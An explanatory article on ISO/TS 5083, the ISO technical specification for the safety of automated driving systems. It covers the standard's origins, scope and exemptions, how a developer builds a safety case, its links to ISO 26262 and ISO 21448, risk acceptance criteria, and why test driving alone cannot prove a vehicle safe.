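# ISO/TS 5083: the ISO specification for the safety of automated driving systems

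## What is ISO/TS 5083 and where did it come from?

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, is a technical specification on the safety of self-driving road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published it on 29 April 2025. It gives guidance on making an automated driving system safe and on demonstrating that it is, covering design, testing and use on the road. ISO wrote it for component suppliers, vehicle manufacturers, companies that run transport services, and regulators.

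The full text has 158 pages and costs 227 Swiss francs from ISO, under a licence that forbids passing it on. Anyone can read the contents list, foreword, introduction, scope and most of the definitions for free. The remaining definitions are public only in a marked-up copy of the final draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024). The requirements, worked examples and annexes are not public, and the clause headings are poor evidence of what the clauses require.

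### The basic terms

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task is everything a driver does from moment to moment, including steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and reacting to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination. Some of the hardware can be outside the vehicle. One ADS can offer several features, such as a highway pilot and automated valet parking, each with its own level of automation.

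The levels of driving automation are defined in a separate classification, ISO/SAE PAS 22736, and run from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a human does at least part of the driving. ISO/TS 5083 covers only levels 3 and 4, which differ in whether a person or the system must respond when something goes wrong.

At level 3 the vehicle needs a "fallback-ready user", a qualified person who is not driving but will respond when the system requests intervention or a failure is evident. They then either drive or bring the vehicle to a safe stop. At level 4 nobody on board has this duty. ISO gives the example of someone in the driver's seat on a freeway, who is a passenger while the level 4 feature is engaged and becomes a driver again on switching it off to leave the freeway. If the system fails while the feature is engaged, the ADS has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself.

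ISO calls the safe stop a "minimal risk condition", which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of an incident when a trip cannot or should not continue. A note links the term to avoiding unreasonable risk, so stopping in a fast lane does not by itself qualify.

Either a failure or leaving the operational design domain (ODD) triggers this fallback. The ODD is the set of conditions the developers designed the system for. In the final draft, ISO names limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. For example, a highway pilot might have an ODD of dry motorways in daylight. When rain starts, that system is outside its ODD even though every part of it works.

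The draft also defines verification and validation, two terms that recur in writing about the document. Verification determines that an object meets its specified safety requirements. Validation determines that the vehicle in operation achieves safety, for a given feature in its intended environment. Suppose the specification requires a pedestrian detector with a range of 40 metres. A detector with that range passes verification, but if the car needs 60 metres to stop, it will still hit people, which validation should reveal.

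### What kind of document it is

The "TS" in ISO/TS 5083 stands for technical specification. Under ISO/IEC (2026), the current edition of the procedural rules that ISO shares with its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, a technical specification may contain normative provisions, which a user must follow in order to conform. Publishing one requires approval from two thirds of the committee's participating members who vote. A technical report needs only a simple majority of those members, but it must be purely informative, with no requirements, recommendations or permissions. The final draft of a full International Standard also needs two thirds, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.

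ISO committees use a technical specification when a subject is still developing or when they cannot yet agree on an International Standard. ISO publishes these documents partly to collect feedback. Its rules allow competing technical specifications on the same subject, provided that none conflicts with an existing International Standard.

David Ward is head of functional safety at HORIBA MIRA, the engineering consultancy that led the British delegation in the working group. In *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, he calls the document the first international engineering standard dedicated to the safety of automated driving systems, and an emerging global consensus. The claim to be first is fair if purely informative reports don't count, but "consensus" is a generous word for a type of document that ISO keeps for unsettled subjects. HORIBA MIRA also has a commercial interest in the specification, because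 it sells training and audits on it.

ISO/TS 5083 is voluntary. ISO (2019), in its guidance on legal statements, describes all its standards and other documents this way and adds that legislation always takes precedence over them. The specification becomes binding only if someone else requires it, for example if a government refers to it in a regulation or a manufacturer writes it into a supplier's contract.

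### From an industry white paper to ISO

ISO/TS 5083 began outside ISO, as a paper on how to build and test level 3 and level 4 vehicles. A group of companies started work on the paper in autumn 2018 and published it on 2 July 2019 as *Safety First for Automated Driving* (2019). Sixty specialists wrote its 157 pages. Audi's press release from the same day, *Automotive and Mobility Industry Leaders Publish First-of-its-Kind Framework for Safe Automated Driving*, lists the eleven companies: Aptiv, Audi, Baidu, BMW, Continental, Daimler, FCA US, HERE, Infineon, Intel and Volkswagen. They described the framework as non-binding and aimed it at passenger vehicles.

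The white paper rests on twelve principles. Their names are:

- safe operation
- safety layer
- operational design domain
- behaviour in traffic
- user responsibility
- vehicle-initiated handover
- operator-initiated handover
- interdependence between the vehicle's operation and the ADS
- data recording
- security
- passive safety
- safety assessment

The companies then refined the principles into capabilities the vehicle must have, chose technical elements to provide them, and arranged those elements in a generic architecture. For perceiving the surroundings, for example, *Safety First for Automated Driving* recommends combining at least three sensor technologies, such as camera, lidar and radar. The overall standard was a "positive risk balance" compared with average human driving.

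On 4 September 2019, two months after publication, the group applied to turn the paper into an ISO technical report. ISO/TR 4804 appeared on 3 December 2020 as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020). The family resemblance is plain from the contents list, which moves from principles to capabilities, elements and a generic architecture, then to verification and validation, and ends with annexes that include development examples and one on deep neural networks. The report also named five key challenges for testing:

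- showing statistically that the risk is acceptable when no driver is involved
- the safety of driver interaction, especially when a person takes over
- scenarios that nobody yet knows about
- the many configurations and variants of one system
- components that use machine learning

Some of its definitions were looser than today's. The minimal risk condition of 2020, for one, did not have to be a stopped state.

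As a technical report, ISO/TR 4804 could describe good practice but not require it. ISO marked it for revision on 11 May 2022. The final draft of its successor, ISO/TS 5083, went to the national bodies for a ballot that ran from 21 November 2024 to 16 January 2025. ISO published ISO/TS 5083 on 29 April 2025 and withdrew ISO/TR 4804 the same day.

In the foreword, ISO lists five main changes. The scope is new, and the normative clauses now have objectives and requirements. The document presents the overall safety strategy differently and clarifies assumptions and requirements that fall on something other than the ADS. It also adds links to cybersecurity. The revised annexes include example applications and more on the safety of artificial intelligence.

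The objectives and requirements matter most, because they turned a description into something a company can conform to. The change to the safety strategy is easy to overlook but takes up many pages. An ADS is safe only if certain conditions outside it are met, and the contents list gives examples such as user training, instructions to first responders and the organisation of a robotaxi service. The subclause on these external conditions runs from page 23 to page 31 and is by far the longest in the normative part.

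### How the 158 pages divide

| Part | Pages | Subject, from the heading |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses 1–4 | 1–7 | Scope, references, definitions, abbreviations |
| Clause 5 | 7–17 | Overview, including the safety case and the use of other standards |
| Clause 6 | 18–22 | Safety strategy |
| Clause 7 | 22–32 | Safety by design |
| Clause 8 | 33–34 | Validation |
| Clause 9 | 34–37 | Operation of the vehicle |
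| Clause 10 | 38 | Considerations for verification and validation |
| Annex A | 39–47 | Example application of the document's concepts |
| Annex B | 48–64 | Safety of artificial intelligence |
| Annex C | 65–68 | Related standards |
| Annex D | 69–72 | Safety principles |
| Annex E | 73–97 | Examples for safety strategy |
| Annex F | 98–128 | Examples for design and verification |
| Annex G | 129–135 | Examples for validation |
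| Annex H | 136–151 | Further examples for verification and validation |

Clauses 6 to 10, which contain the requirements and related guidance, fill about 21 pages. The eight annexes fill 113 pages and are all informative, so a company can conform without following them.

Even in the 21 pages, only part of the text is requirements. Nine subclauses have the heading "Requirements and recommendations", and the pages also contain objectives, general explanation and short "example solutions". In the clause on validation, the objectives, the general remarks, all the requirements and the start of the first example fit on page 33. A clause that short can hardly prescribe methods in detail. Annex G, which nobody has to follow, presumably contains more detailed examples.

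### What the scope covers, and what it exempts

The specification applies to road vehicles, expressly including trucks and buses, which the companies behind the white paper had not addressed. It excludes motorcycles and mopeds. It also does not cover safety during development, though ISO calls this a key consideration in a note. Because ISO counts verification and validation as development, this exclusion appears to extend to test drives of unfinished systems on public roads.

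The scope also exempts any ADS "or related elements" already in operation or under development before publication. Taken literally, this exempts every robotaxi and level 3 system that was on the road in April 2025. Because such systems take years to build, it could also exempt many vehicles that reach the market in the late 2020s.

It is hard to say how far the exemption extends. The definitions do not include "under development", so a company could argue that a 2028 system descends from a project it began in 2023. The scope also does not specify whether a major software update makes an exempt system a new one, or whether an old sensor stays exempt inside a new vehicle. Clause 9 has about two pages on managing changes during operation, which may or may not help.

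Because of the exemption, a regulator, customer or court cannot treat the lack of an ISO/TS 5083 safety argument for an older system as a breach of the specification. The exemption doesn't remove any legal duty, since the document is voluntary. The scope still allows developers of exempt systems to apply the document, and a customer can ask for that in a contract.

### The revision already under way

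On 1 December 2025, seven months after the first edition was published, ISO marked the specification "to be revised" and registered a successor project, ISO/AWI TS 5083 (AWI stands for "approved work item"). ISO/IEC rules allow up to five years before the committee has to review a first edition. The 2025 edition remains the published one in the meantime.

The ISO project entered the work programme at stage 20.00, the start of the preparatory stage, which comes before any ballot. At the end of July 2026, the German standards institute's entry, DIN's *Road vehicles*, still listed it as an approved work item assigned to the working group on safety and cybersecurity for automated vehicles. ISO has registered it as another technical specification, so the current plan is not to make it a full International Standard, which would require a separate two-thirds vote.

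The second edition's registered scope repeats the first edition's word for word, including the exemption for anything under development "prior to the publication of this document". Committees can change a scope while drafting, but if the exemption stays, the cut-off date will move to the second edition's publication. A system that a company began developing in 2026 would then be exempt from the second edition, even though the first applies to it.

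## How does it ask a developer to argue that a vehicle is safe?

ISO calls the argument that a vehicle is safe an "ADS safety case". In the final draft, ISO defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid claim" that the company has developed the vehicle to be free of unreasonable risk for a given feature in a given environment.

A developer has to provide both an argument and evidence. The argument must explain in writing what the test reports show and why that is enough to consider the vehicle safe, so a folder of reports is not sufficient by itself. However well written the argument is, it also needs results to support it.

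Because the definition ties the claim to one feature, a car with both a highway pilot and automated valet parking needs an argument for each. Sensors that are good enough on a motorway may miss a small child next to the car in a garage. According to a note, the argument also has to cover the "reasonably foreseeable" ways people switch the feature on and off, on purpose or by accident. ISO uses that phrase for anything technically possible that happens at a credible or measurable rate. A passenger accidentally knocking a switch with a bag would probably count.

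In a note on validation, ISO adds that the intended environment does not have to equal the ODD, so "environment" can include conditions outside it. ISO doesn't explain why in the note, but the obvious reason is that a system designed for dry roads will sometimes get rained on, and the people around it need to be safe then too.

### Claims and evidence

Safety engineers usually build such an argument from the top down. They start with the claim that the vehicle is safe, split it into smaller claims, and keep splitting until a test or analysis can support each one. Many draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that the safety researcher Tim Kelly proposed. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) uses it for automated vehicles. Its diagrams contain claims, strategies for splitting them, evidence, and the context in which the argument holds.

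An argument can go wrong unnoticed when a developer splits a claim into smaller ones. Suppose a company claims that its robotaxi handles junctions safely, and supports this with fifty smaller claims, one for each junction where it ran tests. All fifty can be true even if the car is dangerous at a junction where it wasn't tested.

Loba and colleagues also separate "risk arguments" from "confidence arguments". A risk argument covers the hazards and what the company did about them, while a confidence argument gives reasons to trust the risk argument. For example, a million simulated kilometres without a collision would be part of the risk argument. A comparison showing that the simulated car brakes like the real one on a wet road would be part of the confidence argument, and without it the simulated kilometres would be weak evidence of safety.

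In their scheme, following standards and obeying the law are separate branches of the argument. Conforming to ISO/TS 5083 would therefore support one branch, and the company would still have to deal with the hazards themselves. They also use "safety case" a little more broadly than ISO does, to mean the argument together with all the documents it refers to.

Most of ISO's own guidance on structuring the safety case is behind a paywall. The published edition's contents list includes a subclause of about two pages on how the document supports a "layered structure" of the safety case. An example in clause 7 concerns how a layered approach makes safety arguments easier to verify. The free pages do not name the layers or give their number. Loba and colleagues mention an earlier layered scheme, which adapts the split between risk and confidence, but nothing public shows that ISO adopted it.

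### From the feature to the road

Clauses 6 to 9 follow the order of a development project. The developer defines the feature, then the criteria for acceptable risk, then the safety requirements. Next, the developer designs the ADS and whatever has to be in place around it, then verifies both. The last steps are validation and operation on the road.

For an imaginary robotaxi, the steps might go like this:

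1. The feature is driverless rides in one city, at up to 50 km/h and in rain of up to 10 mm an hour.
2. A risk criterion caps the rate of injuries.
3. One of the safety requirements is that the car detects heavier rain within ten seconds.
4. The design includes a rain sensor and software that finds a place to stop.
5. Verification checks that the sensor meets the ten-second requirement.
6. Validation checks whether a car that meets all its requirements is in fact safe in wet weather.
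7. Monitoring in service checks whether it stays that way.

This order prevents a company from looking at its test results and then choosing a risk criterion that it has already met.

ISO links the steps with the idea of a "safety capability", a property that the ADS needs to operate safely. The contents list includes capabilities in the examples for defining the feature and for defining safety requirements. According to the final draft, capabilities apply to ordinary driving, the fallback and behaviour after an incident, and some can be organisational. For example, a robotaxi that drives well but blocks an ambulance after a crash would lack a safety capability for behaviour after an incident.

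### Keeping the argument true in operation

A safety argument that is sound when a vehicle launches can be wrong a year later. Clause 9 has subclauses on field monitoring and data collection, cybersecurity monitoring, changes during operation, inspection and repair, and the management of crashes and incidents. These requirements begin on page 37 and the next clause begins on page 38, so they can't be very detailed.

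Each subject bears on the safety argument. Field data can show that an assumption was wrong. After a software update, the test reports describe a version that the cars no longer run, so someone has to decide which tests to repeat. A mechanic who replaces a windscreen may leave a camera slightly misaligned. A crash provides evidence against the argument if the company keeps the data and investigates the cause.

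The EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles are a public example of such duties. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the ADS must record events such as collisions, failures and safe stops, along with the software version running at the time. A footnote recommends enough storage for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. The manufacturer must have processes for analysing incidents and for updating vehicles if a safety gap appears after registration. It must also show that independent internal audits take place periodically, for example every two years.

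### What has to be true outside the ADS

Clause 7.2 covers outside conditions such as user training and instructions to first responders. Most of it is general explanation, and the requirements only start on page 30, seven pages in.

These conditions matter because the argument that the vehicle is safe depends on them. Suppose a company has shown that its car detects pedestrians reliably when the cameras are in their proper position. Its safety argument then assumes that repair shops realign the cameras after every windscreen replacement. If they don't, the company can no longer use its test results to argue that those cars are safe, although they may be.

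Each assumption therefore needs someone responsible for it and a way to check it, which is hard to arrange when the responsible party is a fire brigade in another country.

The EU deals with part of the problem by requiring the manufacturer to submit an operating manual with its application for approval. The manual must cover maintenance, restrictions such as "no snow", and instructions to passengers, operators and public authorities in case of failure. The 2022 text also required the manufacturer to have arrangements with suppliers to ensure that the suppliers' safety management met the rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment from March 2026, extends this to any organisation involved in developing, manufacturing or deploying the ADS, including service providers, which would seem to include robotaxi operators.

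### Example: a robotaxi in heavy rain

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) presents an example argument for automated trucks that drive between depots on motorways and slip roads, with heavy snowfall outside their ODD. The top claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. For this to hold, the truck has to determine conditions such as road type and snowfall correctly, recognise from them that it has left the ODD, and then stop safely.

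The same argument applies to the imaginary robotaxi with a limit of 10 mm of rain an hour. The claims in the table about measuring, recognising and starting to stop are adapted from the truck example. The argument for a robotaxi also needs claims about where it stops and what happens to the people inside.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car measures rainfall correctly | Comparison with a calibrated rain gauge | Depot staff keep the sensor clean |
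| It recognises when the rain passes the limit | Software tests with recorded rainfall | The cars run the software version from the tests |
| It then starts a manoeuvre to stop | Tests of the whole chain from sensor to brakes | Remote staff do not cancel the manoeuvre |
| It comes to rest in a safe place | Track tests in rain above the limit | The tyres have enough tread and the map of stopping places is current |
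| People are safe once it has stopped | Drills with remote staff and fire crews | Someone answers when a passenger calls |

The claim about starting the manoeuvre was missing from the template that Loba and colleagues started with, and they added it while adapting the template to their trucks. Without it, the argument would be complete even for a vehicle that measures the weather perfectly and detects that it has left its ODD, but keeps driving. They treat the omission as a sign that the template itself needs correcting.

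The car makes its stop in rain that is already too heavy for it, so tests in rain of up to 10 mm an hour can't show that the stop is safe. Under EU law, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² in this manoeuvre, except after severe failures. At that rate, a car going 50 km/h stops in about 24 metres and 3.5 seconds. But finding a safe place to stop could take minutes, and the car has to drive through the rain until then. The company must either have evidence from heavier rain or set the limit well below the rainfall at which the sensors become unreliable.

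A storm also hits a whole city at once. A remote operator can talk to the passengers of one stopped robotaxi straight away, but if three hundred stop within ten minutes, most of the passengers will wait, and some of the cars may block the road for ambulances. An assumption about response times that holds on ordinary days fails during the storm, when the safety argument depends on it. A company that only tests single vehicles won't find this problem.

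Once the vehicles are in service, Loba and colleagues would check the claims with "safety performance indicators", measurements with a threshold that triggers an investigation. For their trucks, these include how often the system misses heavy snowfall and how often a manoeuvre to stop safely ends in a safe stop. If the robotaxi missed heavy rain too often, the company might find it had set the threshold badly. It might also have to narrow the ODD or change the sensors, and then rewrite that part of the argument.

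### How UL 4600 differs

The best-known alternative is UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products built around the safety case. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, compare it with ISO/TS 5083 and recommend using the two together. In their account, UL 4600 calls for a safety case that covers the vehicle, the infrastructure and the company's processes, and it gives guidance on qualifying software tools and on safety culture. ISO/TS 5083 concentrates on design, verification and validation, with risk criteria and validation metrics, and also covers monitoring after launch.

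ISO defines a safety case as an argument supported by evidence. Such an argument always depends on assumptions that could turn out to be false, so "proof of acceptable safety" is too strong a description of it.

The recommendation to use both documents still makes sense. As Loba and colleagues (2025) point out, UL 4600 gives criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable, but no process or requirements for constructing the argument. ISO/TS 5083 provides an order of work. A company could plan its project using ISO's sequence, then use UL 4600 to check the resulting safety case for gaps.

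### Writing the argument last

Loba and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that many companies finish the design and the tests first, then assemble a safety argument from the documents they have. They call this "wrapping up" and say it is widespread in the car industry. They base this on their own experience rather than a survey, but their group includes people from a truck maker and a robotaxi company. They also cite a paper by Hobbs and colleagues, who think ISO 26262, the main standard on electronic faults in cars, can be read as leaving the argument until just before launch. Loba and colleagues add that ISO 26262 does allow developers to go back and repeat earlier steps.

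With this habit, a company tends to argue from whatever evidence it has. If nobody tested the robotaxi's stopping manoeuvre in very heavy rain, an engineer writing the argument in the last month has a strong incentive to make do with the tests in light rain. Loba and colleagues link this bias to severe incidents in other industries, and cite the official review of the fire that destroyed the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230.

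They propose to fix this by developing the argument together with the vehicle, starting at the concept stage. Kelly, whose work they build on, describes three versions: a preliminary one after the requirements review, an interim one after the first design and early validation, and a complete one before the system enters service. An early draft would show the gap in the rain tests while there was still time to fill it.

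ISO/TS 5083 gives a developer some help in arguing that a vehicle is safe. It covers risk criteria and safety requirements before design, so a company can plan its tests around the claims it will need to support. It also has a separate clause on operation, so safety work continues after launch.

But a developer cannot tell from the order of the clauses when to write the argument. The safety case is described in clause 5, which has no subclause headed "Requirements and recommendations". All nine subclauses with that heading are in clauses 6 to 9, and none of them has the safety case in its title. Unless the requirements behind the paywall forbid it, a company could follow every step in order and still leave the argument until the last month. Loba and colleagues cite ISO/TS 5083 as a standard that reflects safety by design, but their example of a standard that treats the argument as work for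 the whole life cycle is ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

### Which laws require a safety argument

EU law has required a safety argument since 2022 for the approval of fully automated vehicles, a category that excludes level 3. The European Commission's regulation covers vehicles that serve a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and automated valet parking. The approval authority must check that the manufacturer's "safety argumentation" meets the performance requirements and that the manufacturer has done what the documents describe. The argument must show that the ADS does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario.

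The authority uses spot checks and tests, so it does not have to trace every claim to its evidence. The most confidential analyses stay with the manufacturer, which must make them available for inspection and keep them for ten years after production ends. Even after approval, the manufacturer remains responsible for the safety of the ADS throughout its lifetime.

The 2022 regulation came out almost three years before ISO/TS 5083, so it could not cite it. The 2026 amendment came out after the specification, but its articles, changes to the assessment rules and performance requirements for valet parking don't mention it.

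On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They take effect in January 2027, according to an AI-generated summary attached to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

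GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the forum adopted two texts. One is a UN Regulation, for countries that approve vehicles before sale under a 1958 agreement. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. Each country then starts its own process for adopting all or part of a Global Technical Regulation, and can decline if it gives the reason in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The Global Technical Regulation therefore creates no duty for American developers until the US government acts on it.

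The safety case is central to both. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft required manufacturers to submit claims, arguments and evidence showing that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. According to session reports excerpted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

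Neither those excerpts nor NHTSA's notice mentions ISO/TS 5083, although NHTSA says that international standards organisations took part in the work. It is unclear whether the adopted texts cite it.

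## How safe is safe enough, and what do ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 contribute?

A safety case has to show that a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, so a developer first has to decide how much risk is reasonable. Here ISO/TS 5083 draws on two older standards. ISO 26262 (2018 edition) covers functional safety, which concerns faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 (2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns systems that behave dangerously without having a fault.

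### A broken camera and a blinded one

Suppose an ADS uses a camera to detect pedestrians, and a loose connector cuts off the picture. The camera no longer works as intended, so ISO 26262 applies. The developer might add a circuit that detects the missing picture and software that then brings the car to a safe stop.

Now suppose the camera works perfectly, but the car turns west at sunset and the low sun washes out the picture. A new camera of the same type would do no better. ISO 21448 covers this case. In its terms, the camera has a "performance insufficiency" and the sun is the "triggering condition". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) presents these terms alongside those of ISO 26262. The developer could add radar, make the car slow down, or exclude low sun from the ODD.

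ISO 21448 also covers gaps in the specification, whereas ISO 26262 takes the specification as given. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind BMW's first level 3 system, uses potholes as an example. If nobody specified that the car must slow down for potholes, a car that hits one at full speed has not malfunctioned, so an analysis under ISO 26262 will not find the problem.

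In driver assistance, the two standards have fairly separate roles. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system that limits its steering force to prevent violent swerves, while the driver corrects gentle ones. At level 3 and above, no human is steering, so the same sensors and software must both be free of dangerous faults and detect their surroundings well enough.

### What ISO/TS 5083 borrows

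The final draft uses the ISO 26262 definition of unreasonable risk, which is risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition contains no number and does not specify who judges. The draft's list of terms does not define "risk" itself, which ISO 26262 defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

The "risk acceptance criterion" comes from ISO 21448, where it is called an "acceptance criterion". It can be qualitative or quantitative, and the examples include a maximum number of incidents per hour. Another compares an unwanted steering movement with a gust of side wind that drivers are known to handle, but this comparison is of little use for a level 4 car with nobody at the wheel.

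ISO also changed the meaning of "failure". ISO 26262 defined it as the "termination" of an intended behaviour due to a fault, and ISO/TR 4804 kept that definition. The draft changes "termination" to "deviation". If a fault makes a camera report every pedestrian two metres too far away, that now clearly counts as a failure, even though the camera is still running. An error caused by low sun still does not count, because a failure requires a fault.

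ISO/TS 5083 defines "harm" as injury or damage to people's health, as ISO 26262 does. A dented car is therefore an "incident" but not harm. The narrow definition matters for robotaxis that get in the way of emergency services. Koopman and Widen cite 74 such cases reported by the San Francisco fire department, none of which had been definitively shown to have hurt anyone. UL 4600 uses a broader concept of "loss", which includes damage to property and the environment.

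Finally, the draft has no normative references. In an ISO document, a normative reference turns some or all of another document's content into requirements. A company can therefore conform to ISO/TS 5083 without conforming to ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, except where the specification itself contains the same requirement. It can also conform to those two standards without conforming to ISO/TS 5083, so a customer who wants a supplier to follow all three documents should name all three in the contract.

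### From one goal to a choice of criteria

In the introduction to ISO/TR 4804, ISO named two aims, to achieve a positive risk balance and to avoid unreasonable risk. A positive risk balance includes the expectation that automated vehicles will cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers. According to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), the idea goes back to a German ethics commission of 2017, and the German car industry in particular adopted it as its guide.

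The definitions in the final draft of ISO/TS 5083 omit "positive risk balance" and include the more general "risk acceptance criterion" instead. This change is smaller than it looks, because ISO had already described positive risk balance in a 2020 note as one of the concepts a developer could consider when setting acceptance criteria.

ISO 21448 offers several such concepts. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list four:

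- Positive risk balance: the system prevents more harm than it causes.
- ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"): the developer reduces the risk until further measures are no longer reasonable.
- Minimum endogenous mortality: the system adds very little to the death rate of the age group least likely to die.
- GAMAB (from the French for "at least as good overall"): the system is at least as safe as a comparable one already in use.

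The choice between positive risk balance and ALARP can change the result. Suppose a robotaxi is slightly safer than human drivers, and a cheap nozzle that cleans its camera would make it safer still. The robotaxi already has a positive risk balance without the nozzle, but under ALARP the company would have to fit the nozzle.

### Why the usual hazard analysis fits badly

Engineers need more specific requirements than a criterion for the whole vehicle. Under ISO 26262, they derive these through a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They list the ways a system could malfunction and the situations in which that could happen. For each combination, they rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs, and how well the people involved could still avoid an accident.

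These ratings of severity, exposure and controllability determine an "automotive safety integrity level" from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Some combinations need only ordinary quality management. For the rest, engineers write safety goals, which are top-level requirements such as avoiding unintended full braking.

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that HARA does not suit an ADS. Unless the ODD is very small, the number of situations is practically infinite, so engineers cannot show that their list is complete. HARA also treats exposure as a fixed input, but an ADS influences which situations it gets into. For example, a car that slows down near parked vans will need emergency braking less often.

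Their third reason is that a fault that is dangerous with a human driver need not be dangerous with an ADS. If a fault limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt, a human driver who expects full braking may hit someone, but an ADS that detects the fault can drive more slowly and keep a longer distance. The fourth reason is that HARA uses one frequency for all times and places, although snow depends on the season and pedestrians run across some streets much more often than others.

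The argument about completeness is weaker for a narrow feature. BMW's system works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues derived its requirements from a list of hazardous scenarios, but they know of no method that guarantees such a list is complete.

### A budget for injuries

Warg and colleagues propose starting from the injuries instead. The developer sets a maximum frequency for each class of harm, such as light injury, severe injury and death. This set of limits is the "quantitative risk norm". The developer then sorts all possible incidents into types, for example collisions with pedestrians at under 10 km/h, and gives each type a share of the limits. For every class of harm *j*, the following must hold:

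Σᵢ fᵢ · pᵢⱼ ≤ Fⱼ

Here fᵢ is the frequency of incident type *i*, pᵢⱼ is the probability that such an incident causes harm of class *j*, and Fⱼ is the limit. In one of their examples, 70% of slow collisions with pedestrians cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. Each incident type then gets one safety goal, which is to keep its frequency below the permitted level.

As an invented example, suppose the limit for severe injuries is 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one in 100 million hours. If the developer allows 2 × 10⁻⁷ pedestrian collisions per hour and expects 2% of them to cause a severe injury, these collisions account for 4 × 10⁻⁹ severe injuries per hour. That leaves 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for all other causes.

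If the car has one critical encounter with a pedestrian per 1,000 hours, the permitted probability of a collision per encounter is 2 × 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one collision in 5,000 encounters.

Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, do the same calculation with a risk norm based on Swedish accident data. They allow one impact with a pedestrian at 10 to 20 km/h per million hours. On urban roads with a speed of 70 km/h, they assume that a pedestrian appears on the road once every 10,000 hours, so at most 1% of these appearances may lead to such an impact. In their example, the probability is 5% for a car driving at 60 km/h, or one impact per 200,000 hours, so the car has to drive more slowly on those roads. Their approach can therefore reduce risk by changing how the car drives, whereas HARA would have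 treated the exposure and the hazard as given.

The list of incident types is complete by definition, because every conceivable collision belongs to one of them. But a type such as "any collision with a pedestrian" does not tell an engineer how to avoid one, and Warg and colleagues acknowledge that much of the complexity moves to the design. They also expect controversy over a document that states how many people a company may injure or kill per hour of driving. They answer that current standards implicitly contain such limits too.

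Annex E of ISO/TS 5083, on safety strategy, lists an example that sounds similar to the method of Warg and colleagues, but no public source confirms that ISO adopted their method.

### Why driving alone cannot prove it

Test driving can confirm a limit like 10⁻⁸ in principle. Betschinske and colleagues give the formula from ISO 21448 for a test in which the harmful event never occurs:

t = −ln(α) / F

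Here *t* is the amount of driving, *F* is the limit, and α is the accepted probability that an overly dangerous system passes by luck. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and its negative logarithm is about 3. The invented limit of 10⁻⁸ therefore requires 3 × 10⁸ hours without a severe injury, which would take a thousand cars 34 years of driving day and night.

A system whose true rate was a tenth of the limit would still have a 26% chance of failing this test by causing at least one severe injury in that time. The developer could not then simply add more hours, because repeated extensions would make bad systems more likely to pass. The formula also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful if the software changes during those 34 years.

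According to the draft of ISO/TS 5083, about as much real-world test driving as for current level 2 systems "seems appropriate" for level 3. Betschinske and colleagues, who quote this sentence, object that the usual calculation for level 2 gives an infeasible amount of driving at higher levels. The draft's suggestion is reasonable only if other evidence establishes most of the safety claim.

A developer could split the claim and, in the invented example, test the collision probability per encounter separately. Confirming 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes about 15,000 encounters without a collision, which is feasible in simulation and perhaps partly on a test track. The developer also needs evidence for the frequency of encounters and the share of severe injuries. The uncertainties add up, so two estimates at 97.5% confidence each give a combined result at 95%.

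Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce test driving, including simulation and splitting the claim into parts. All had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### From the vehicle to its parts

Splitting the claim further, down to single sensors, would save even more testing. For level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down a quantitative target for the vehicle into performance that engineers can verify in each component, but Werling and colleagues criticise it for being vague about how to do this. ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence, assumes that this breakdown already exists.

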